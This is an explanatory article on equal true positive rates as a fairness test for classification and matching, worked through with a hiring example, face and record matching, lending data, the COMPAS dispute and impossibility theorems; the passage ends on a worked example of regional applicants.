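# Equal True Positive Rates as a Test of Fairness in Classification and Matching

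## What equal true positive rates mean

Equal opportunity is a statistical test of fairness for classifiers. A classifier is a rule, usually a computer model, that sorts cases into two classes, such as lend or refuse, interview or turn away, and same person or different people in two photographs. Among those who should receive the positive decision, the test compares the share who do receive it across protected groups, which are groups defined by a characteristic, such as gender or race, on which the decision should not discriminate. The classifier passes if the shares are equal. Statisticians call this share the true positive rate (TPR), so the criterion is also called true positive rate parity. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) named it equal opportunity. Researchers now compute it routinely, and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026)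 still lists it among three standard notions of group fairness.

### Scores, thresholds and true labels

Most classifiers first give each case a score, a number that rises with the evidence for a positive, and then classify every case above a threshold as positive. The textbook chapter *Classification* uses body mass index as an example of a score, calculated as weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Treating everyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes turns that score into a classifier, though probably not a very accurate one.

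Lowering a classifier's threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives. A classifier that accepts everybody finds every positive but also accepts every negative. A true positive rate therefore describes a model at a particular threshold, and two groups can have equal rates at one threshold and unequal rates at another. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), which deals with automated tools for human resources, lists this sensitivity among the measure's weaknesses.

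Whether a decision was right depends on the true label, Y, which is 1 for an actual positive (the borrower repays, or the two photographs show the same person) and 0 for an actual negative. The classifier decides without knowing the label, so an evaluation needs cases where someone has since learned it, or at least has a label they are willing to rely on.

### The four cells and the rates

A confusion matrix is a table of counts for the four possible combinations of decision and label. A true positive (TP) is an actual positive that the classifier accepts, and a false negative (FN) is one that it rejects. A false positive (FP) is an actual negative that the classifier accepts, and a true negative (TN) is one that it rejects.

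Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women for a job, and 400 of the men and 200 of the women are true matches.

| | Men who match | Men who do not | Women who match | Women who do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 320 (TP) | 60 (FP) | 120 (TP) | 80 (FP) |
| Rejected | 80 (FN) | 540 (TN) | 80 (FN) | 720 (TN) |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 200 | 800 |

Every rate in the debate about group fairness is calculated from these counts. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The base rate is the share of a group that is actually positive, and the selection rate is the share that the classifier accepts. The true positive rate, which many fields call recall or sensitivity, is the share of actual positives that the classifier accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted cases that are actual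 positives.

| Rate | Fraction | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 860/1,000 = 86% | 840/1,000 = 84% |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | 400/1,000 = 40% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 380/1,000 = 38% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 320/400 = 80% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 60/600 = 10% | 80/800 = 10% |
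| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 320/380 = 84% | 120/200 = 60% |

The classifier is nearly as accurate for one group as for the other, but it accepts 80% of the men who suit the job and only 60% of the women who do, a TPR gap of 20 percentage points. Accuracy hides this gap because 800 of the 1,000 women are not matches, and correctly rejecting 720 of them raises the classifier's accuracy for women. Counting the suitable people it wrongly rejected would hide the gap too, since there are 80 in each group. The gap appears only when each 80 is divided by the number of suitable people in that group, 400 men and 200 women.

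Recall and precision are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, which here is the number of suitable women the classifier accepts. Recall divides that number by the number of women who suit the job, while precision divides it by the number of women the classifier accepts. Both are 60% in the women's column only because those two denominators happen to be equal.

*AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) describes true positive rate parity as a way to ensure that a model's accuracy is equivalent between groups. This is correct only if "accuracy" means accuracy among the actual positives. In the ordinary sense, the job classifier is almost equally accurate across groups but fails the test badly.

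### The criterion and its neighbours

Write Ŷ for the classifier's decision (1 for accept), Y for the true label and A for the protected group. A classifier satisfies equal opportunity when

True positive rates are equal when P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b) for all groups a and b, which means that truly positive cases (Y = 1) are equally likely to be predicted positive (Ŷ = 1) in every group.

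True positive rates are equal when actual positives have the same probability of being accepted in every group. Every actual positive is either accepted or missed, so the false negative rate is 1 minus the true positive rate, and equalising one equalises the other. With more than two groups, a common summary of the disparity is the largest rate minus the smallest. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) defines the disparity in false negative rates for face images this way.

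The formula requires the true positive rates to be equal, but they can be equal at any level. The job classifier could pass by accepting 160 of the 200 matching women, 40 more than now, which would raise their rate to the men's 80%. It could also pass by accepting only 240 of the 400 matching men, which would lower their rate to the women's 60%. Even a classifier that accepts nobody passes, because every group's rate is zero. A report that the rates are equal is therefore of little use unless it also includes the rates.

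Four other criteria are often discussed alongside equal true positive rates, and no classifier can meet all of them when base rates differ between groups, except in special cases.

- Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The job classifier meets the second half (10% and 10%) and fails the first. Hardt, Price and Srebro define this stricter criterion first and present equal opportunity as a relaxation of it.
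- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, whatever the true labels. The classifier accepts 38% of men and 20% of women, so it fails.
- Predictive parity requires equal precision. It fails here too, at 84% against 60%.
- Calibration within groups requires that, among people with a given score, the share who turn out positive is the share that the score states, in every group. If the score is 0.7, then 70% of the men who have it and 70% of the women who have it should be true matches.

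The confusion matrix cannot show whether a score is calibrated, because it records decisions and not scores. Calibration also does not guarantee predictive parity. Hardt and colleagues point out that a score can mean the same thing in both groups and still give unequal precision once a threshold is applied, because the people above the threshold may score mostly far above it in one group and mostly just above it in the other.

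A test of equal opportunity uses only the decision, the true label and the group for each case. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious because they ignore what the features mean and how the model uses them. An outsider can therefore run the test on a system whose workings are secret. However, Hardt and colleagues construct two scenarios with exactly the same statistics. In one, the most accurate score relies on a proxy for race, such as the language a family speaks at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs by race and directly predicts repayment. Many people would judge the two scores differently, but no oblivious test can tell them apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore don't treat a pass as proof of fairness, and they treat a failure as a reason to look harder rather than proof of unfairness.

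### A new name for an older idea

The formula was already more than forty years old when the 2016 paper named it. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces it to the American debate over educational and employment tests that followed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1973, Nancy Cole defined fair use of a test as equal true positive rates in all subgroups. Robert Linn described equal precision the same year, without advocating it, and in 1976 Petersen and Novick considered what is now called equalized odds.

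Robert Thorndike had proposed a different criterion shortly before. It requires the number of people a test selects, divided by the number who would succeed, to be the same in each group. In the job example that ratio is 380/400 = 0.95 for men and 200/200 = 1 for women, so by Thorndike's measure the classifier is close to fair and, if anything, slightly favors women. But the ratio doesn't measure whether the people selected would succeed, and 80 of the 200 selected women would not.

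The debate died down by the end of the 1970s without agreement on a criterion. In 2001, Cole called the results of that research "ultimately disappointing".

The moral idea of equality of opportunity is even older and much broader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* arranges its versions by how many influences on success they rule out. A formal view requires only that no law or open exclusion keep anyone from competing. A meritocratic view ("careers open to talents") adds that the best-qualified candidate should win. More demanding views also require that social disadvantage not determine who can become qualified. The philosopher John Rawls held a view of this kind, which *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) summarizes as "Equally talented babies should have equal life prospects".

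The statistical criterion is closest to the meritocratic view. It accepts the true labels as given and requires only that qualified people have the same chance of being selected, whatever their group. Suppose that just 200 of the 1,000 women suit the job because prejudice kept many of the others out of the relevant schools. Rawls would object to that, but the TPR does not reflect it, because women who never got the training count as actual negatives. The criterion does require more than the formal view, at least as *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) translates that view for algorithms. In that translation, the protected attribute is removed from the data and the same requirements apply to everyone. A classifier can meet both conditions and still miss a far larger share of the qualified women than of the qualified men.

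### What a match is

Matching is classification of pairs, such as two records, two photographs, a person and a job, or a user and a film. A positive means that the two belong together, and the true positive rate becomes the true match rate. What counts as belonging together depends on the kind of matching.

In identity matching, the pair consists of two records or two images, and a true match means that both come from the same person (or the same product, or the same publication). Whether a pair is a true match is a matter of fact, even if nobody has recorded the answer. Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues (2023) describe record matching in *Through the Fairness Lens*. A matcher gives each pair a confidence between 0 and 1 and declares a match above a threshold, which was 0.5 for most of their data sets. They built one test set from a list of computer science faculty. They garbled the names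 in one copy of the list and counted a pair as a true match when both records had the same scholar's identifier.

A matcher classifies pairs of records, and usually few of the pairs are matches. If two databases hold the same 1,000 people, there are a million possible pairs and only 1,000 true matches, so a matcher that rejects every pair is 99.9% accurate but has a true positive rate of zero. For this reason, Shahbazi and colleagues recommend the true positive rate and precision over accuracy for detecting unfairness in matching. The two records in a pair can also belong to different groups. An auditor can count the pair towards a group if either record belongs to it, or examine each combination of groups separately. The second method gives no true positive rate for two groups whose records can never refer to the same entity, because there are no true matches between them.

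The procedure is much the same for faces. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The result is called a "mate" score if the photographs show the same person and a "nonmate" score if they show different people. A mate score below the threshold is a false negative. One-to-one matching checks a claimed identity, as when someone unlocks a phone or an officer checks a passport. One-to-many matching searches a gallery for the person in a photograph. In its plain-language summary of the study, NIST explains a demographic differential as a difference between groups in an algorithm's ability to match two images of the same person. This difference is a TPR gap, although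 the study also applies the term to false positives.

A match can help or harm the person matched. An airline that compares its passengers with a no-fly list, one of the examples in Shahbazi and colleagues, stops the people it matches, whereas a retailer that compares its customers with a list of big spenders sends the matches exclusive offers. The formula for the true match rate is the same in both cases. Similarly, lenders sometimes label default as the positive class, so a false positive is a borrower who would have repaid but was predicted to default.

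In job matching the pair is a person and a position, and a true match is someone who would do the job well. *Fairness in AI* (Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the criterion with 20 men and 10 women who apply for a job. Ten of the men and six of the women are good matches. If the employer hires five of the ten well-matched men, equal opportunity requires it to hire three of the six well-matched women. Demographic parity requires equal hiring rates among all applicants, whether or not they are good matches, so an employer that hires 10 of the 20 men must hire 5 of the 10 women.

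The example stipulates who the good matches are, but no real employer knows this. In 1966, Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in employment testing as unequal chances of being hired for people with equal probabilities of success. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that Guion saw a problem with this definition, because employers can observe success or failure only after selection and can never observe the probability of success. The true label in job matching is therefore a prediction or a judgement, often a recruiter's.

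In recommendation, the pair is a user and an item the system might show them, such as a film, a product, a job vacancy or another person. The positive decision is to show the item, and a true match is an item the user would have wanted to see. The usual evidence of a match is behaviour such as a click, a purchase or a reply, which exists only for items the system showed. When the item is a person, as on a dating site, a true match may require both people to be interested. Protected groups can then be defined among the users who receive recommendations or among the people recommended, and a system can have equal true match rates across groups in one case but not in the other.

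## When to demand equal true positive rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity as a replacement for demographic parity, then a common definition of fairness in machine learning. They argued that requiring equal selection rates can hide unfair treatment and rule out a perfect classifier. Requiring equal true positive rates, they argued, always allows a perfect classifier and places the burden of poor predictions on the decision maker. Each argument holds only under certain conditions, which determine when equal true positive rates are worth demanding.

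### The case against equal selection rates

An employer can meet demographic parity by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women. In the job example, 400 of the 1,000 men and 200 of the 1,000 women suit the job. Suppose the employer accepts 380 men, 320 of them suitable, and then picks 380 women at random. Both selection rates are 38%, but the employer has accepted 80% of the suitable men and only about 38% of the suitable women, or 76 of the 200. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen without ill will, when the training data contain few members of one group. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, likewise object that demographic parity doesn't require selecting the most qualified people within a group.

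Comparing true positive rates would expose this employer, but not every careless one. An employer that picks 800 of the 1,000 women by lot accepts about 160 of the 200 suitable women and about 640 unsuitable ones. It still passes, because its true positive rate is 80% for both groups and equal opportunity doesn't limit false positives. Carelessness now hurts the employer more, though, since it ends up with about 640 bad hires. Equalized odds would expose this employer too, because its false positive rate is 80% for women and 10% for men.

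A perfect classifier fails demographic parity when base rates differ between groups. If 40% of the men and 20% of the women are suitable, it accepts 40% of the men and 20% of the women. To pass, it would have to reject suitable men or accept unsuitable women. It passes equal opportunity because its true positive rate is 100% in both groups. Hardt and colleagues add that their criterion becomes easier to meet as predictions improve. That is true if predictions improve for everyone, but a lender that gets better only at predicting white applicants widens its gap in true positive rates.

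I think the perfect classifier proves less than it seems to.

A perfect classifier also makes no false positives and has 100% precision in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity too. Requiring a fairness criterion to allow perfect classifiers therefore rules out demographic parity, but it doesn't favor equal opportunity over the remaining criteria, and an imperfect classifier generally can't meet all of them when base rates differ. A classifier is also perfect only in the sense that its decisions match the labels, so if the labels reflect past prejudice, it reproduces that prejudice. Gajane and Pechenizkiy therefore see an advantage in demographic parity, which needs no labels, for fields such as employment, housing and credit, where discrimination is well documented. Hardt and colleagues themselves advise users to choose reliable target variables and warn that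 measurements of the target may be biased.

### Who pays for poor predictions

The incentive argument starts from a profit-seeking lender that predicts repayment badly for a small group and so refuses many members who would have repaid. Because the group is small, the lender loses little profit and has little reason to study the group more closely. The people it refuses are harmed by its errors but can't improve its model.

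If the lender must equalise true positive rates, it has to lower the group's threshold until it approves the same share of good borrowers there as in other groups. Because its scores are poor at distinguishing who in the group will repay, it also lends to more people who will default. The lender bears those losses and can reduce them by collecting better data. Hardt and colleagues describe this as transferring the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected class to the decision maker.

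"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" estimated how much profit a lender would lose by requiring equal true positive rates across races, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. People counted as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months, and a loan was assumed to be profitable when the chance of no default exceeded 82%. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would not have defaulted had a much harder time qualifying than white or Asian ones. Equal true positive rates, which the paper calls equal opportunity, kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

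The exact percentages depend on the set-up. Hardt and colleagues measured default on any account because its higher rate makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see. At the usual cut-off for prime loans, that rate was 18%, compared with about 2% for an individual new loan. The calculation also holds the scores fixed, so it estimates how much the criterion would cost lenders but not whether they would respond by buying better data.

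In some cases, requiring equal true positive rates probably wouldn't lead lenders to improve their predictions. Under equal opportunity, a lender loses less by predicting a group badly when the group is small, so the incentive to improve is weakest for the smallest groups. Equalized odds gives a stronger incentive, as Hardt and colleagues acknowledge, because the lender must then classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. A lender can also comply by refusing more good borrowers from the group it predicts well, which may be cheaper than research. The lender doesn't bear all the harm from a bad loan, either. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* describes how a default lowers the borrower's credit score, which makes the next offer worse.

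*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) observes that error rates affect what an applicant gains by becoming qualified. That gain is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the original job example, it is 70 percentage points for men (80 − 10) and 50 for women (60 − 10). The employer that accepts 80% of women at random has equalized the true positive rates, but a woman gains nothing by training for the job, because her chance is 80% either way. Where people can choose whether to qualify, equalized odds gives both groups the same incentive to do so, which equal opportunity does not guarantee.

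### Choosing a criterion

Four questions help to decide whether equal true positive rates are the right demand.

1. Does a positive decision help or harm the person? Hardt and colleagues had "advantaged" outcomes in mind, such as a loan, a college place or a promotion. When the positive decision is a penalty, equal true positive rates protect nobody from a wrongful one.
2. Who bears each kind of error? The rate to equalise first is that of the error which hurts the people being judged. If both errors hurt them, equalized odds is the better choice.
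3. Can the decision maker trust the true label? If not, equal rates may only mean that the system repeats the same prejudice consistently. The remedy is a better label or a criterion that doesn't use one.
4. Are places limited? If not, the decision maker can raise the lower rate without taking anything from the other group.

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* gives a medical example of the case where both kinds of error cause harm. An invasive examination benefits a patient who has the suspected disease and harms one who doesn't. Fairness then requires that ill patients of each race have the same chance of getting the examination, and that healthy patients of each race have the same chance of avoiding it.

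When an employer has too few places for all the suitable candidates, equal true positive rates require it to hire the same proportion of suitable men as of suitable women, such as half of each. The criterion doesn't determine which suitable candidates it hires. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* describes a hypothetical law firm that shortlists every certified paralegal and then draws lots, which equalises the true positive rates on average. An employer that wants the best candidates, not just suitable ones, needs a label with more than two values.

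When a website notifies its members of job vacancies, a missed match means that a suitable person may never hear of the job, while a false match means one more message to delete. Sending another message costs almost nothing, so the site does not have to limit how many members it notifies. It is right to demand equal true positive rates here, provided the site has a reasonable label for who suits a job. The site should meet this demand by finding more matches in the group it serves worse. It should still monitor false positives, since people who receive too many irrelevant notices may stop reading them.

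A watchlist calls for a different criterion. Suppose an airport compares travellers' faces with photographs of wanted people. An alert harms the traveller, and a false match leads officers to stop an innocent person. A missed match mainly harms the public. With equal true positive rates, the system would catch the same share of wanted people in every group, but officers could still stop innocent members of one group far more often. If a million innocent travellers from each of two groups pass through, and the false positive rates are 0.1% and 0.3%, officers wrongly stop 1,000 people from one group and 3,000 from the other. The airport should therefore keep false positive rates low and equal, and monitor true positive rates for security.

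The two cases follow the same principle. The favourable decision for a traveller is to go through unhindered, and innocent travellers should receive it. If "cleared" is the positive class, the true positive rate is the share of innocent travellers whom the system clears, or 1 minus the watchlist's false positive rate. A watchlist with equal false positive rates across groups therefore satisfies equal opportunity for innocent travellers.

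### The moral view behind the criterion

In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari and colleagues derive statistical criteria from economists' models of equal opportunity. In their model, each person deserves a benefit D, which depends only on things society may hold them accountable for, and actually receives a benefit A. The person's advantage is U = A − D. Rawls's principle holds when people who deserve the same benefit have the same prospects of advantage, whatever their group.

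Now let the true label stand for what people deserve and the decision for what they get, so that U = Ŷ − Y. A suitable applicant has an advantage of 0 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so suitable applicants have the same prospects in every group exactly when true positive rates are equal. An unsuitable applicant has an advantage of 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected, which makes equal false positive rates the corresponding condition. Together the conditions are equalized odds, and equal opportunity is the half that concerns people who deserve a positive decision. Other assumptions about desert lead to other criteria:

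| Criterion | What a person deserves | What a person gets | Moral view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | The true label | The decision | Rawls |
| Demographic parity | The same as everyone else | The decision | Rawls |
| Equal precision, for acceptances and rejections | The predicted label | The true label | Luck egalitarianism |

The derivation explicitly assumes that everyone with the same true label is equally deserving. Heidari and colleagues warn that labels at best reflect the current state of affairs, which past injustice may have tainted. They would use equalized odds on these moral grounds only after examining that assumption for the case at hand.

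Luck egalitarians hold that unchosen circumstances should not affect how well people do. The economist John Roemer put this into practice by comparing each person only with others in the same circumstances. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three, and Ben has seven. On their reading of Rawls, Alice and Bob should have the same job prospects. On Roemer's view, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because she ranks first among the women and he ranks first among the men. An employer that applied Roemer's view by selecting the same top share of each group would equalize selection rates, but not necessarily true positive rates. The table links luck egalitarianism to precision through a different argument, which holds people accountable for their predicted risk. Similarly, the law can punish drunk drivers for the risk they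 took even if they never crash.

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, by Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, disputes the Rawlsian reading because, by the time an algorithm judges people, it is too late to give them the equal start in life that Rawls wanted. Arif Khan and her co-authors instead treat measuring present qualifications accurately as a matter of formal equality of opportunity, which on their account also requires a test to be equally valid for every group. Their example is the SAT, an American college admission test, which underestimates students who couldn't afford to prepare for it. Equal true positive rates fit this reading well, because a test that misses a larger share of capable poor students than of capable rich ones is partly measuring wealth. This seems the better interpretation for most uses, since repayment and job performance reflect what people can do now rather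 than what they could have done with an equal start.

Since equal rates can be equally low, some egalitarians would accept a gap if it leaves the worst-off group better off. They would prefer true positive rates of 85% and 70% to 60% for both groups.

### Injustice before the decision

Treating present qualifications as given also means accepting whatever produced them. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society in which any child may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. The judges may be accurate, but the children's upbringing has already decided the result. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* describes a modern case, in which an investment bank gives women smaller portfolios and slower promotions than men. When a senior post opens, the men are better qualified and win it, and the experience they gain there helps them win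 the next one. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering", and it can happen even if the bank has equal true positive rates at every round.

Gajane and Pechenizkiy cite a related complaint by the philosopher Richard Arneson, that equality of opportunity can't deal with stunted ambition. Arneson was criticizing Rawls's principle, but the point applies at least as strongly to the statistical criterion, since the confusion matrix omits a woman who never applied because everyone discouraged her.

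The usual reply is that employers need people who can do the work, and banks need borrowers who will repay, not people who would have done so under other circumstances. It is also hard to separate what people owe to effort from what they owe to luck. Arif Khan and her co-authors describe a gifted child in a circus family, who practises hard because the family encourages her and gets more encouragement because she practises.

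This reply justifies an employer's use of present qualifications, but it doesn't make the resulting distribution of jobs just. It also leaves the employer free to decide what counts as qualified. A company willing to train its recruits can count everyone who can code as an actual positive, with or without a degree, and it must then avoid missing those who couldn't afford university. Universities have reason to go further, because a university place is itself a chance to become qualified. For admissions, *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* suggests Roemer's method, which ranks applicants against others from similar circumstances.

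### What people choose when researchers ask them

Surveys of the public have produced conflicting results, apparently because the researchers asked in very different ways. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, inferred people's views from their choices between pairs of equally accurate algorithms. For each of up to 20 pairs, participants saw the true labels of ten imaginary people and both algorithms' predictions, then chose the more discriminatory algorithm. Demographic parity best matched the choices of 80 out of 100 participants when the algorithms predicted crime, and 73 out of 100 when they predicted skin cancer. Equal false negative rates, which are equivalent to equal true positive rates, best matched the choices of only 4 participants for crime and none for skin cancer.

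The crime result is weak evidence about equal opportunity, because a false negative there means the algorithm rates a reoffender as safe, which favours that person. The cancer result is more relevant, since a missed cancer harms the patient, but it depended on how the information was presented. When Srivastava and colleagues displayed the group disparities to a further 20 people per scenario, demographic parity matched the answers of 17 people in the crime scenario and only 9 in the cancer scenario.

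Other researchers explained the definitions and let people choose. In *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024), Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States about hiring, an employee award and a student art prize. Equal opportunity was the most popular of four definitions in Japan and the United States. Chinese participants most often chose equalized odds, and French participants preferred equal numbers of positive decisions for each group, whatever the groups' sizes. These results cover only the 1,533 of 4,000 participants who answered at least half of the comprehension questions correctly. In a smaller study, *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), participants slightly preferred equalized odds for assessing the risk of child maltreatment.

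People choose equal opportunity less often when they can also choose definitions that compare individuals. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, spent nearly two hours with each participant on a credit-scoring system. The 26 people in the main analysis picked the features that mattered to them, such as gender or age, and a fairness definition for each, making 128 pairings. They chose equal opportunity 20 times and demographic parity never. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, 31 times. It requires that the decision stay the same if only a person's gender, for example, were changed. In 28 pairings they devised their own definition, sometimes by combining equal opportunity with counterfactual fairness. Twenty of the 26 used different definitions for different features. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), also about credit, one of 18 participants chose equal opportunity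 and none chose demographic parity. Seven wanted equal selection rates among people alike in relevant respects, such as their jobs or savings.

For job matching, the best-known evidence of this kind is less informative than its size suggests. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) asked 837 American crowd workers to choose between two hypothetical models 20 times. About 89% showed no particular preference for any fairness measure, and a cluster of 41 people favoured equal opportunity. But 94.8% of the participants had experience developing machine learning models, so few of them were lay people. Yokota and Nakao also found it difficult to distinguish a preference for equal true positive rates from a preference for high ones.

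Job seekers seem to care a great deal about high true positive rates. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hiring systems with randomly varied features. Participants were 28.5 percentage points more likely to choose a system when it wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants rather than 30%, which means a true positive rate of 90% rather than 70%. An independent bias audit added 6.8 points. The descriptions didn't state what an audit would find, so the experiment can't measure how much job seekers value equality itself. But the results suggest that applicants would object if an employer closed a gap in true positive rates by rejecting more qualified people from the better-served group.

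## What equal true positive rates conflict with

An employer that equalizes true positive rates between groups will usually still have a gap in the share of accepted people who turn out to suit the job, the share of applicants it accepts, or both. When base rates differ between the groups, this is mathematically unavoidable for almost any imperfect classifier.

### Base rates and precision

Take a group in which a share p of the people are actual positives. The classifier accepts a share TPR of them, which is p·TPR of the whole group. It also accepts a share FPR of the actual negatives, which is (1 − p)·FPR of the group. Adding the two gives the selection rate, and dividing the correct acceptances by all acceptances gives precision:

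selection rate = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

In the running example, 40% of the men and 20% of the women suit the job. Suppose the employer improves its classifier until it accepts 80% of the suitable people and 10% of the unsuitable people in both groups, so that it satisfies equalized odds. Its results for men don't change, and it now accepts 160 suitable and 80 unsuitable women out of 1,000. It selects 38% of the men and 24% of the women, and its precision is 84% for men and 67% for women. One in three accepted women is unsuitable, compared with fewer than one in six accepted men. Accepting 10% of the unsuitable people lowers precision more for women because unsuitable women outnumber suitable women four to one, compared with three to two among men.

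If the men's results stay fixed and the women's true positive rate stays at 80%, the employer can equalise one more measure by choosing how many unsuitable women to accept.

| What else is equal | Unsuitable women accepted | Women's FPR | Women's precision | Women's selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 80 | 10% | 67% | 24% |
| Precision | 30 | 3.75% | 84% | 19% |
| Selection rate | 220 | 27.5% | 42% | 38% |

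Equal true positive rates can therefore coexist with equal precision, even though the base rates differ. But the employer would have to distinguish suitable from unsuitable applicants much better among women than among men. If it can't, it can equalise precision only by choosing less accurately among the men, accepting 160 unsuitable men instead of 60, which lowers the men's precision to the women's 67%.

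The precision row also meets Thorndike's criterion, since the employer accepts 0.95 people for every suitable person in both groups. This happens because Thorndike's ratio (the selection rate divided by the base rate) always equals the true positive rate divided by precision, so groups that match on any two of these three measures also match on the third.

### What the theorems prove

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used the same arithmetic to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (Procaccia and de Raaij, 2026), reproduces ProPublica's figures. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants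 and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, of whom 51% of the Black and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. Putting those base rates and ProPublica's error rates into the formula gives a precision of about 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. Chouldechova rearranged the formula to isolate the false positive rate:

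FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ, so equal precision is incompatible with equalized odds. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* notes an exception for a classifier that makes no false positives. Its precision is 100% in every group, and it can still miss the same share of positives in each.

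A positive decision harms the defendant here, as it does on a watchlist, so the favourable decision is a low-risk rating. Of the people who did not reoffend, about 55% of the Black defendants and 77% of the white defendants received it. Chouldechova calculated how such a gap affects sentences under a simple policy that gives the maximum sentence to everyone rated high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. The difference in average sentence between Black and white non-reoffenders is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences, even when precision is equal. If the sentences are a year apart, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not have reoffended receive sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than their white counterparts.

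Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores rather than decisions. It concerns three conditions, which are calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. Balance for the positive class requires that actual positives have the same average score in every group. In one of their examples, women who want to see a football advertisement should score as high on average as men who want to see it. Balance for the negative class requires the same of actual negatives. Under the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

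A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its actual negatives, and y the average score of its actual positives. A calibrated score averages p over the whole group, so p = (1 − p)x + py, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). This makes x two-thirds of 1 − y when the base rate is 40%, and a quarter of 1 − y when it is 20%. Two groups with these base rates can have the same x and y only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0.

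Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three conditions can hold, even approximately, only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

It still allows calibration together with balance for the positive class alone, which is the counterpart for scores of equal true positive rates. If suitable people average 0.7 in both groups, the equation gives unsuitable men an average of 0.2 and unsuitable women an average of 0.075. As with precision, the score has to separate suitable from unsuitable people more sharply among women than among men.

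Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, extended the result to Thorndike's criterion. Outside the special cases, a classifier can satisfy at most one of three conditions: equalized odds, equal reliability of both acceptances and rejections, and Thorndike's equal ratio of predicted to actual positives. This limit does not apply to equal opportunity, because it is only half of equalized odds. Defrance and De Bie, in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, identified the largest sets of common definitions that a binary classifier can satisfy together.

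### The same standard, different rates

True positive rates can also differ when an employer holds everyone to the same standard and gets every probability right. Suppose it accepts everyone whose probability of suiting the job is above 0.6. Of 1,000 applicants from the north, half have a probability of 0.9 and half 0.5. Of 1,000 applicants from the south, half have a probability of 0.9 and half 0.1. On average, the employer accepts 450 of the 700 suitable applicants from the north, or about 64%, and 450 of the 500 from the south, or 90%.

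The employer accepts the 500 strongest applicants from each region, and 450 of each 500 suit the job, so precision is 90% in both. But the employer rejects another 250 suitable northerners, who are among the applicants with a 0.5 probability of being suitable. So it accepts 450 of the 700 suitable northerners, a true positive rate of 64%, and 450 of the 500 suitable southerners, a rate of 90%. The northerners have the higher base rate but the lower true positive rate because so many of them are just below the threshold.

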